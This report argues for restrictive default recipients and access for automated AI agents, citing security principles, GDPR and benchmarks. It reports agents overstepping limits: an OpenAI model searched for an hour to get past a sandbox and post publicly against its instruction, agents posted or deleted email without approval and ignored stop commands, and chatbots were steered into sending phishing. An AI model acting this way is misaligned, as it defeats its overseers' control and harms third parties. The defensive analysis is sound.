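# Restrictive default recipients and access for automated AI actions

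## What a restrictive default is and where the idea comes from

A restrictive default is a starting setting that gives software only the reach and access it needs to do its job until a person approves more. The software here is an agent, a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending email, editing files or posting in a chat channel. People start some of an agent's work by hand, but an automated task starts on a schedule or in response to an event, such as an incoming message, and often runs with nobody watching. The task's creator is the person who set it up and on whose behalf it runs.

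What an automated task can do depends on whom it may contact, what it may read and who may trigger it. The trigger matters because whoever can start a task can often also give the agent text to read, and agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which they wrongly treat text in a document, message or web page as an instruction. Under a restrictive default, a new task might message only its creator, open only the folder it needs and start only on its schedule. Any change that lets it reach more people or read more data needs explicit approval. The concern is practical, since automated actions have already reached people they should not have.

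### An example: the weekly sales summary

Suppose an agent reads a company's sales records every Friday and writes a one-page summary. Its creator could point it at any of four destinations. (The company and the numbers are invented.)

| Destination | People or addresses | External | External share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The creator | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| The team channel | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| The mailing list "sales-all" | 240 | 12 | 5% |
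| A channel shared with a customer | 31 | 14 | 45% |

The audience of an action is everyone who can see its result, including members of groups and channels and anyone who holds a link. An external recipient is anyone in the audience who is outside the creator's organisation. Audience size alone is a poor guide to risk here. The customer channel has about an eighth as many people as the mailing list, but it has more external recipients, and they work for a customer who might find other customers' prices in the summary.

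The four destinations look much the same in the agent's tool call because each is one short name or address. Nobody can tell from the name "sales-all" that twelve of its addresses belong to outsiders. To find that out, a system needs a resolver, which is ordinary code that looks up the people behind an address, list or channel name.

The starting audience is the set of people a new task may reach before anyone approves more. For the summary, a sensible starting audience is the creator alone. If the summary works well for a few Fridays, the creator might ask to post it in the team channel. If someone approves, the system records a grant that lists the task, the audience, the approver and an expiry date. That grant covers the 8 people in the channel but not the mailing list. A creator who wants every message checked can use a draft-only setting, which lets the agent write a message but requires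 a person to send it.

### Why filters and prompts do a different job

A content filter might stop a message that contains a card number or an insult, but the sales summary contains neither. Its figures are accurate, and they are useful in the team channel but damaging in the customer's. A limit on recipients can keep the summary out of the customer's channel, but it would not stop a badly wrong summary from reaching the creator, so anyone who runs agents probably wants both controls.

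An instruction in the prompt, such as "send this only to me", is a request to the model. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, such instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows, because the program enforces the permission rules. When the model attempts an action, the program checks the deny rules first, then the rules that require asking a person, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrower allow rule. The program refuses any action that matches a deny rule, even if the model has misread its instructions or followed an injected one.

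Lecture slides from UT Austin draw a related distinction between what an agent can access and when it must ask for permission. According to the slides, access should be limited by a boundary that holds "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing". A restrictive default needs both a boundary around the starting audience and a point at which a person decides whether to move that boundary.

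### Fail-safe defaults and least privilege

The idea of a restrictive default is about half a century older than today's agents. When many people began sharing one computer, its builders had to decide which users and programs could access which files. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles for such systems, two of which are the most relevant here.

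The principle of fail-safe defaults is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Nobody has access by default, and the system identifies the conditions for granting it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit E. Glaser with suggesting the principle in 1965, and Saltzer (1974) had already listed it among the lessons of building Multics, an early multi-user operating system.

They argue that every protection mechanism will contain mistakes, and that the type of mechanism affects whether people notice them. When access is based on permission, a mistake tends to shut out someone who should have access, which people notice quickly, but when it is based on exclusion, a mistake tends to let someone in, which may never be noticed in normal use. For the sales summary, the creator could use an allowlist, which is a list of permitted recipients, with everyone else refused. If the allowlist leaves out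 one of the 8 teammates, that teammate will probably ask where the summary went. If the creator instead keeps a list of forbidden outsiders and misses one of the 12 on "sales-all", that outsider receives the company's figures every Friday.

Saltzer and Schroeder add that in a large system some objects will get too little thought, so the default determines who can access them. For example, a channel opened next month will not be on any existing list, so an agent restricted to an allowlist cannot post there, while an agent restricted only by a list of forbidden destinations can. The same reasoning supports failing closed, which means refusing an action when a check fails, times out or gives no clear answer.

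The argument for restrictive defaults depends on somebody noticing the refusal, which is less likely when the task is automated. A colleague who never expected a summary will not miss it, and the creator may not be watching. A system that refuses an unattended task should therefore tell the creator, because a safe failure can go unnoticed just as an unsafe one can.

Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it shortens the investigation afterwards because fewer programs could have misused the privilege. If the summary task can read only the week's sales records, a message sent to the wrong 240 addresses cannot contain the payroll. A task therefore needs limits on what it can read as well as on whom it can send to. The 1975 glossary uses the term "confinement" for the combined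 problem of letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought fixed permissions were fairly easy to design and permissions that can change were hard. In their example, finding out whether a user named O'Hara could get access to file X means checking the file's access list, whether O'Hara can change that list, whether O'Hara can change who is allowed to change it, and so on. The same question applies to AI agents. An agent allowed to post only in an 8-person team channel can reach more than 8 people if it can also invite others to the channel.

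They also described a "prescript", a rule that a person must follow before getting access, meant to create an opportunity for human judgment. The approval step in a restrictive default is a prescript. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one should be reviewed carefully, but it may turn out to be fine.

### Article 25(2) of the GDPR

European data protection law contains a similar rule, written to protect the people whom the data describe. Article 25(2) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. By default, the controller must process only the data that each specific purpose requires. This limit covers how much data it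 collects, how extensively it processes them, how long it stores them and who can access them. In particular, personal data must not by default become accessible "to an indefinite number of natural persons" without "the individual's intervention". The United Kingdom's current version, in its chapter *Controller and processor*, keeps the same wording.

PANELFIT's *Analysis of Data Protection by Default in Art. 25(2) GDPR* illustrates the duty with a social network whose users can show a post to anyone from close friends to everybody. The article's sentence about indefinite numbers of people is harder to apply to workplace agents. A public web page reaches an indefinite number of people, but the list "sales-all" has 240 addresses, a large but definite number, so on a plain reading the sentence does not cover it. The broader duty to limit access to what the purpose requires would still apply.

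There is also the matter of whose intervention counts. On a social network, the person who changes the setting is often the person whose data are at stake. A sales summary that names customers' staff is different, because the creator who approves a wider audience is not one of the people it describes. A company could run a careful approval process and still not have obtained "the individual's intervention". (If the summary holds only totals that identify nobody, the article does not apply.)

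The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) explains the duty. It applies to controllers of every size and to systems that predate the regulation. The duty doesn't require any particular technical measure, but controllers should be able to show that the measures they chose are effective. They are also responsible for processing that suppliers carry out for them, so a company that buys an agent product cannot simply blame the vendor's default settings.

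### Why the default matters when people can change it

A large body of experiments suggests that many people leave default settings unchanged, which is why the choice of default matters. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out choice, where the option is already selected, with an opt-in choice, where people must select it themselves. Preselection raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the average increase was about 27 percentage points. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports a larger effect in a well-known case, where 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when it was the default, compared with 50% when it was not.

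Effects varied far more than chance would produce. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and two were negative. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. *The Limits of Defaults* reports that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

The pooled studies cover choices such as vaccination and pricing programmes, so applying them to an agent's settings page is an extrapolation, though it seems a reasonable one. Defaults could also encourage broad access, since a product that starts each task with a whole channel preselected may lead creators to think the vendor recommends it. If the average effect carried over, about 27 more creators in every 100 would end up with a given audience when it was preselected than when they had to choose it. Many creators would still widen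 a narrow preselected audience with one click and little thought, so a restrictive default also includes an approval step before a wider setting takes effect.

### A working precedent: the Amazon SES sandbox

Amazon Simple Email Service (SES), which lets programs send email in bulk, has restrictive defaults that don't depend on AI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, places every new SES account in a "sandbox". AWS's *Request production access (Moving out of the Amazon SES sandbox)* lists the current limits. An account in the sandbox can send only to verified addresses and domains, which the account holder has proven they own, or to a simulated mailbox for testing. It can send at most 200 messages in 24 hours and one message per second.

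The service's features work as usual in the sandbox, apart from some functions for managing blocked addresses. A developer can build and test a whole mailing system there, and if a faulty loop sends the same message over and over, at most 200 copies a day go out, all to inboxes the developer has verified. The sandbox is mainly meant to prevent fraud and protect senders' reputations, but AWS says it also guards against "accidental sends".

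To have the restrictions lifted, the account holder files a request that gives a website address and states whether the mail is mainly marketing or transactional (such as a password reset). The account holder must also confirm that they will write only to people who explicitly asked for the mail, and that they have a process for handling bounced messages and complaints. AWS gives a first answer within 24 hours. An automated system screens requests first, approving some without manual review and turning back those with too little detail. According to AWS, the decision is up to its Trust & Safety team, and ordinary technical support can neither approve a request nor overturn a refusal. AWS does not give specific reasons for a refusal, but the account holder can appeal.

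Giving the decision to someone other than the requester follows another of the 1975 principles, separation of privilege. If a lock needs two keys held by different people, one person's mistake or deception is not enough to open it. The rest of the design suits agents less well. A single approval lets the account write to any recipient, so someone who needed to reach one customer can then reach everybody. The reviewers also look for spam, so the process would not catch a confidential report sent to the wrong client.

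The sandbox has a subtler gap. If the creator has verified the company's domain and "sales-all" is an address on that domain, the sandbox would accept a sales summary addressed to it. The daily quota would not stop the message either. AWS's *Service quotas in Amazon SES* specifies that quotas count recipients rather than messages, but the list counts as one recipient because the company's mail server expands it into 240 only after SES has sent the message. The summary would then reach all 12 outsiders, even though the account had never left the sandbox.

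## Cases in which automated actions reached people they should not have

The misdirected sales summary is an invented example, but since 2024 agents and other automated tools have sent real messages to people who should not have received them. The public cases cannot show how often this happens, because they include only incidents that somebody noticed and was willing to describe. Controlled tests are a better guide to rates, while the public cases are more useful for working out which limit was missing. The causes differ a good deal, so a default that would have prevented one incident would not have prevented another.

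### A private answer became a forum post

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer at the company asked an in-house agent to analyse it. According to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, the agent did the analysis and then posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, adds that the reply was meant only for the engineer.

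Somebody then followed the incorrect advice. According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), it was the employee who had asked the original question. For almost two hours afterwards, engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its internal scale.

The main facts are well attested, since they come from internal documents and Meta has confirmed the incident, but Meta disputes where the blame lies. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes a Meta spokesperson's statement to The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". A footer identified the author as a bot, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. In Meta's view, an engineer who had known better or made other checks would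 have avoided the problem. The company also said nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that there was no evidence that anyone exploited the access. An employee told The Information that other security issues had made the incident more severe, so the post was probably only part of the cause.

The engineer wanted an analysis to read, but the agent posted it on a forum without anyone's approval, where everyone with access to the thread could see it. Meta is right that the agent made no technical change itself, but posting is also an action.

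If the agent's default audience had been the engineer alone, it would not have posted the advice on the forum. Read-only access would also have prevented the post, and the agent could still have analysed the question. A draft-only setting would have prevented it too and given the engineer a chance to spot the mistake. None of these restrictions would have corrected the advice, so the engineer could still have believed it and pasted it into the thread, which might have led to the same two hours of exposure.

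A rule that looked only for external recipients would have missed this incident completely, because everyone involved worked for Meta.

### Two instructions named different destinations

Published accounts of the Meta case don't mention any technical limit on where the agent could post. OpenAI had such a limit in an internal test, but it failed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the test, which gave a model built to work alone for very long periods the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. Under the contest's instructions, however, entrants submit results as a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, on the code-hosting site GitHub.

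The model found a real improvement to the training method. It then followed the contest's instructions and opened a pull request in the public repository, where anybody could read it. To do so, it had to get past a sandbox that was supposed to block outside access. It found a weakness after searching for an hour. Earlier models had given up on the pull request when the sandbox blocked them.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive record submissions cite it. One of the six came from another AI agent, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The evidence is about as strong as it can be for an incident of this kind, since OpenAI was admitting a fault in its own model and the later submissions are public. The damage was small because the post contained only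 a training technique, but a customer's data would have been just as hard to recall.

The contest's instructions were ordinary directions for human entrants, and nobody had planted them to mislead a model. Agents often encounter similar text, such as a form that asks for a copy to go to another department, so they can end up with two destinations without any attacker being involved. Software that enforces the creator's choice can settle the conflict without relying on the model to rank the instructions correctly.

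In this case, though, the permitted destination was narrow and software enforced it, which is close to what a restrictive default calls for. A default is only as strong as the code that enforces it, and a model that keeps trying for an hour will test that code much harder than an employee who picks the wrong channel by mistake. Anyone who sets a recipient limit for a persistent agent should assume the agent may look for a way around it.

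Repeated attempts to reach a forbidden destination are a warning sign, and a system set to stop the task after a few of them would have had most of that hour to do so. After pausing internal access to the model, OpenAI took a similar approach and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. The company had concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, partly because in another run the model had worked around a scanner that blocked it, using steps that could each look acceptable.

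OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier sessions with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing resources, but failed. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, because the set was small, OpenAI did its own grading, and a replayed session does not always unfold as the original did.

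### An instruction to wait disappeared

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. Something similar seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, when an agent deleted email despite an instruction to wait for approval. No message reached the wrong person, but the case is relevant because many people would also use such an instruction to control what an agent sends.

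Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces Yue's account of using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can clear inboxes, make reservations and send messages on its user's behalf. She asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It put hundreds of emails in the trash or the archive anyway. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

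Yue says the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the program around the model replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. She believes the shorter version left out her instruction. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which presumably never reached that limit. Testing on a small example can therefore miss this failure.

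The evidence is Yue's own posts and screenshots, and she has no obvious motive to invent a story that embarrasses her. The cause of the deletion is less certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and did not know whether she had missed one.

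In the screenshots, the agent replies that it remembers Yue's rule and broke it. Yue had just restated the rule in her question, so the reply is poor evidence that the rule was still in the model's context when it was deleting email. The agent also reported that it had saved the rule to a memory file, which may help the rule survive the next compaction, but the rule is still a request to the model.

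Read-only access to the inbox would have prevented the deletions, whatever their cause. For outgoing messages, the equivalent is a mail account permission that lets the program write drafts but not send them. This permission stays in force no matter how much of the conversation the program discards. If the restriction is only written in the prompt, it could be lost halfway through a long task, and the creator might find out only from the people who received the messages.

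### An old invitation supplied the recipients

Sometimes nobody gives an agent a list of recipients, because a tool takes the list from somewhere else. The best-documented example involves an Ontario hospital and Otter.ai, an AI tool that joins online meetings, transcribes them and writes summaries. The facts come from *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario to the unnamed hospital.

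A physician who left a hospital in June 2023 had been using his personal email address, contrary to hospital policy, for a regular online meeting at which doctors discussed patients with liver disease. The organiser didn't take him off the invitation when he left. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that closing his hospital email account did not remove his personal address from the guest list.

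More than a year later, in September 2024, the former physician installed Otter.ai on his own device and gave it access to his calendar, which still contained the meeting invitation. On 23 September the tool joined the meeting and recorded it, although he did not attend. The doctors discussed seven patients, and the transcript included names, diagnoses and treatment. After the meeting the tool automatically emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the participants and to the former physician, as the account holder.

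The recipient list had 65 people on it. When the hospital asked them to delete the email, 53 confirmed that they had done so or had never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The regulator thought the hospital should have made that request itself. When the regulator wrote to the hospital in October 2025, 13 months after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation that Otter.ai had deleted the recording.

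A regulator's letter is a strong source, though most of its facts came from the hospital. On those facts, the tool used its access to a calendar to attend what was scheduled there and shared the result, without violating any instruction. Scassa notes that it can do this without any direct step by the user.

Sending a transcript only to the person whose tool made it is safe only if that person is entitled to the information. In this case, it would have cut the number of recipients from 65 to one, but that recipient was a former employee with no right to hear the meeting.

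Sending the summary only to the tool's owner would also have made this breach harder to find. The hospital learned of the recording because the summary arrived in its staff's inboxes. Otherwise, the former physician would still have had a transcript about seven patients, and the hospital might never have known. This doesn't justify the wide mailing, but it means the organisation holding the data needs its own way to notice an uninvited tool.

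Two of the regulator's eight recommendations deal with who can get into a meeting. The hospital had already revised its policy to ask staff to check the participant list and remove unapproved AI tools before discussing patients. The regulator went further and asked the hospital to use software to enforce a virtual lobby, where the host must admit each participant by hand, for every meeting in which staff discuss patients' health information. It also asked for an audit of how the hospital removes access, including calendar invitations, when someone stops working there.

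Those two measures address what went wrong better than the firewall rule the hospital had introduced, which blocks such tools for people on the premises. The physician no longer worked there, so the rule would probably not have affected his account. An expiry date on the invitation might also have worked, since the guest list in effect gave people access that dated from before June 2023 and that nobody had reviewed.

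### Agents wrote to strangers

In December 2025, a group of agents in AI Village wrote to hundreds of people who had no connection with them. AI Village, a project run by the non-profit Sage, gives several agents a computer each, sets them a shared goal and publishes what they do.

AI Digest's own project page, *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), records the goal that staff set on 22 December. The ten agents were to do as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The goal did not specify whom the agents could contact or cap the number of messages they could send.

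The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to software developers and teachers. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts and received one clearly positive reply, from the owner of a chair-caning business. These figures come from an AI-written summary that is labelled as possibly containing mistakes. Two well-known programmers complained. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, answered "Stop," and Dan Abramov asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed that spamming people is not kind.

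The firmest evidence concerns a third programmer, Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go language. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the episode from the project's published logs. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in public code records and, over about six minutes on Christmas Day, wrote and sent him an email. It then checked that its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. This confirmed that the email had gone out, but not that the recipient was pleased, which was what the goal required. Pike posted a furious response.

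The email ended with a notice that the project publishes all conversations with the agent by default. Anyone who replied would therefore have been writing publicly, perhaps without having seen the notice. A limit on whom an agent may write to does not restrict who can read the replies.

The agents had not broken any instruction about whom to contact. Their goal rewarded contact with many people, and the staff had not set a limit on recipients, though they could have done so beforehand. They had some warning from the project's own November report, which Willison quotes. According to that report, the project's Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors, and the agents had made up most of the addresses.

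After the complaints, the staff told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents had already begun preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, and by the project's account the staff had to add a ban on GitHub pull requests and comments 37 minutes later. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, said the staff probably should have changed the prompt sooner. He said the agents had email because the project studies whether they can do things like run a shop or organise an event, which they can't do without reaching people.

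A software-enforced rule that agents may write only to people who have written to them would have stopped the thank-you emails. Willison first thought that the staff should simply have disabled the email accounts. He then realised that agents with unrestricted web browsers could open new accounts with another provider, so some instruction in the prompt was unavoidable. Restricting which sites the browser could open would reduce the need to rely on the prompt, but it would also make the agents less useful.

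Willison's main objection was that no person had reviewed the messages. A draft-only setting would have addressed this, and the time needed for review looks manageable at this scale. At one minute per message, checking the 300 emails in the earlier episode would have taken five hours over two weeks. A business that sends thousands of messages a day could not check each one this way.

A smaller case from early 2026 shows how access to one messaging app can expose a user's whole address book. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw to email him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also wrote to random contacts, he told Bloomberg (*AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages*, 2026).

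Boyd is the only source for this account, and it is not clear what he had asked the agent to do in iMessage or why it sent the messages. The full report, The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), includes a response from Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator. He said the software is unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understand the risks, and that the main security breaches come from users who have not read the guidelines. If so, that is an argument for a narrower default, because it would protect users who don't read them.

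The digest needed only one recipient, Boyd. An allowlist with only his address and number would have protected his wife and his contacts, although he might still have received several hundred messages. A quota such as the 200-message daily limit in Amazon's email sandbox would have cut off a burst of 500 sent within a day, but it would have let the first message to a stranger through.

A separate control limits who may write to the agent. By default, OpenClaw now puts direct iMessage conversations into a "pairing" mode, in which the user approves the people who write to it.

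Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* reports an anonymous Reddit user's claim that ChatGPT found addresses for the FBI through a linked Gmail account and emailed the bureau. The newspaper could not verify the claim, and the original post has since disappeared from Reddit. The evidence consists of screenshots in which the chatbot appears to admit sending the email. Even if they are genuine, a chatbot's admission is much weaker evidence than a copy of the sent message or a log from the mail provider, so the case should not influence the choice of default.

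### An outsider chose the recipient

Boyd and the AI Village staff were running agents for their own purposes, but a customer-service chatbot takes requests from anyone who visits a company's website, and some can send email. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes how outsiders can misuse a common feature that emails the visitor a copy of the conversation.

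A visitor to a company's chatbot can influence what its email contains, by steering the chat, and where the email goes. If the company does not check that the address belongs to the visitor, the visitor can have the chatbot send a message of their choosing to someone else. The message comes from the company's real support address, so the recipient has good reason to trust it. In one case the researchers got a chatbot to send a phishing email from the company's support address to a target they had picked.

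This is security research, and it contains no evidence that criminals have used the method. The researchers work with Intigriti, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, in which firms pay outsiders to report weaknesses. They do not name the chatbots' owners, which makes the finding hard to check independently. The wider project, which also covered many other weaknesses, earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends, so some firms evidently took parts of it seriously. The researchers say most security teams would consider the basic transcript trick worth noting but not urgent.

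That may be because the trick doesn't have to expose any secrets. Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer, whom The Star quotes on OpenClaw, assesses agents by a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, the ability to communicate externally and exposure to untrusted content. A transcript feature can do harm with only the last two, because an attacker can use it to send messages in the company's name. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf*, adds that even a chatbot that resists prompt injection can be misused if it doesn't check who is making the request.

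Some defaults that suit internal tasks do not work for a customer service chatbot. A chatbot that could write only to its creator could not serve customers, and few companies could afford to have a person approve every transcript. A list of permitted domains would also fail, because customers' addresses are on many different domains.

A more practical limit would be for the company to send transcripts only to an address that the customer had confirmed before the chat, for example by clicking a link when opening an account. Everyone else could download the transcript from the chat window. Amazon's email sandbox relies on verified addresses in the same way. The company has to check who controls the address, because a sender's name on an incoming email is easy to forge. In the phishing case, the chatbot accepted a forged sender as proof that it was talking to the customer.

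## How often agents exceed their instructions, and whether a written rule is enough

Measuring how often agents exceed their instructions requires counting both the runs that went well and those that went wrong. Two research projects did this in 2026, and two others collected users' complaints and public incidents. Their findings also bear on the objection that restrictive defaults in software may be unnecessary if a creator can tell an agent whom to contact.

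### AuthorizationBench: agents with nothing to stop them

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AuthorizationBench, a test based on 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised. Each task has an instruction, conditions for completing it and a list of actions that would go beyond the instruction. In one task, the user wants to know why some code won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum. During one run, the agent found the right fix but also posted sensitive code in a reply from the user's account. Much like the agent at Meta, it completed the task but exceeded its authority.

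The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure. Four models attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, the programs that give a model tools and manage its session. These 24 configurations produced 6,864 runs. The tools did not block forbidden actions, because the researchers wanted to see what agents would do with nothing to stop them. An agent could always finish the task without overstepping. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but never volunteered advice.

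Agents did something on the forbidden list in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 13.5% of its runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's, so a model's behaviour may change when a company moves it from one agent product to another.

Overall, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1% of runs) as at low effort (19.3%). They also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task, so completion doesn't show that an agent stayed within its instructions. A creator who checks only that the Friday summary arrived could easily miss that the agent also sent it somewhere else.

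Agents were not clearly more careful when an overstep could hurt someone, for example by giving private information to the wrong person. The researchers compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it would and 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference small enough to be chance. It would therefore be unwise to rely on an agent to notice that a summary is too sensitive for a particular channel.

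Another comparison used 87 pairs, each with an ordinary and a malicious version of the pressure to overstep. Ordinary pressure might be an urgent-looking item next to the one the user asked about, a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or a colleague without authority who makes the extra action sound reasonable. The malicious version used prompt injection. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under injection, and the rate under ordinary pressure was higher for all four models and all three harnesses. A filter that catches injected instructions would do nothing about ordinary pressure. The result doesn't show that injection is less dangerous, because these injections were fixed and a real attacker can keep rewriting the text until it works.

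Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only an association. More cautious agents may ask more and also overstep less, and some tasks may make the boundary easier to spot. In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a question and an overstep, the agent asked nothing until after its first overstep, when it was too late for an answer to prevent it. The simulated user also always replied and always refused a forbidden proposal, whereas a real user may be asleep when an automated task runs, or may approve out of habit.

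### Why 19.2% is not an everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues' design doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond its authority in one of them. They started from known failures and put a temptation in every task, whereas much everyday work offers no reason to overstep. If one in ten of a company's tasks contained a comparable temptation, and agents overstepped in 19.2% of those and in none of the others, the overall rate would be about 2%. Nobody knows the real proportion of tempting tasks, and it probably differs a lot between companies.

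Some features of the test can instead make it undercount how often agents overstep. The researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so an agent could overstep in some other way without affecting the score. They also limited runs to five minutes and 35 turns, which left out failures that develop over hours.

A language model judged the runs and agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100. In one of the disagreements, the user had asked the AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the message also included the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human considered this an overstep, but the model did not. A recipient limit would have allowed the message either way, because the recipient was correct.

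Failures are also less evenly spread than the average suggests. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, which gave 720 combinations of task and agent. In 24.3% of these, at least one of the three runs included an overstep. If each run had an independent 19.2% risk, about 47% of combinations would have included one. Evidently some combinations fail repeatedly while many others rarely fail.

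If the recurring sales summary goes only to its creator for several Fridays, that is some evidence that it will do so again, provided the agent and its surroundings stay the same. It is far from a guarantee, because agents completed the task without overstepping in 75.7% of these runs, but only 63.6% of the combinations had that result all three times.

### User reports don't supply the missing rate

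Reports from ordinary use avoid the problem of artificial temptation, but they have other problems. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user had not expected. They sorted the 6,623 separate failures in these posts into 23 categories.

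In 7.5% of the failures, the agent acted outside the scope of its task. In another 4.2%, it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and in 1.2% it asked when it should have gone ahead. Information was exposed in 2.5%. These percentages are shares of reported failures, not of all tasks.

Reddit complaints about agents failing to ask outnumbered complaints about asking too much by 276 to 81. This gap may partly reflect what people choose to post, since they are probably more likely to write about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, participants rated unnecessary questions as one of the least serious failures. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had essentially no correlation with how many participants had experienced it.

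Only one of the 14 participants who assessed exposure of information had experienced it. This is not very reassuring, because people may not notice such exposure. Across the categories, participants expected more serious failures to be harder to spot. The sample also leans towards coding communities, so the figures may not apply to agents that mainly send messages.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases of AI incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They also divided the incidents into low autonomy, where the user takes part in each step, and high autonomy, where the agent leads and the user mostly delegates, approves or watches. All 12 kinds occurred at both levels. Some high-autonomy incidents harmed people who had never used the agent, and some were irreversible.

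The researchers argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how much an agent does between points of human involvement. Whoever deploys the agent decides this, so the same model can fail differently on the same task. Choosing the default recipients is one such decision, and it can limit how far a failure spreads even if the model is no better. The evidence for the general argument is reasonable, but it cannot show which settings are safest, because the databases contain failures that attracted attention without the successful runs needed to calculate a failure rate, and the reports seldom record details such as which approvals the agent needed.

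### DelegationBench: when models ask first

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) studied whether models act or check with the user first, the decision that comes just before an overstep. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Ten models answered every scenario five times, and three computer science students labelled the same scenarios for comparison.

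Most of the scenarios come in 48 matched pairs, 12 for each of four features. The two versions in a pair are meant to differ only in that feature. If the feature affects a model's decisions, the model should choose to act less often in one version than in the other.

| Feature that changes | Change in models' rate of acting, in percentage points (range across ten models) | Change in the students' majority choice to act, in percentage points |
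|---|---|---|
| The user did not ask for this action | −100 to −78.3 | −8.3 |
| A mistake would cost more | −65.0 to 0 | −10.0 |
| Nobody can undo the action | −63.3 to −16.7 | −10.0 |
| Other people will see the result | −16.7 to +1.7 | 0.0 |

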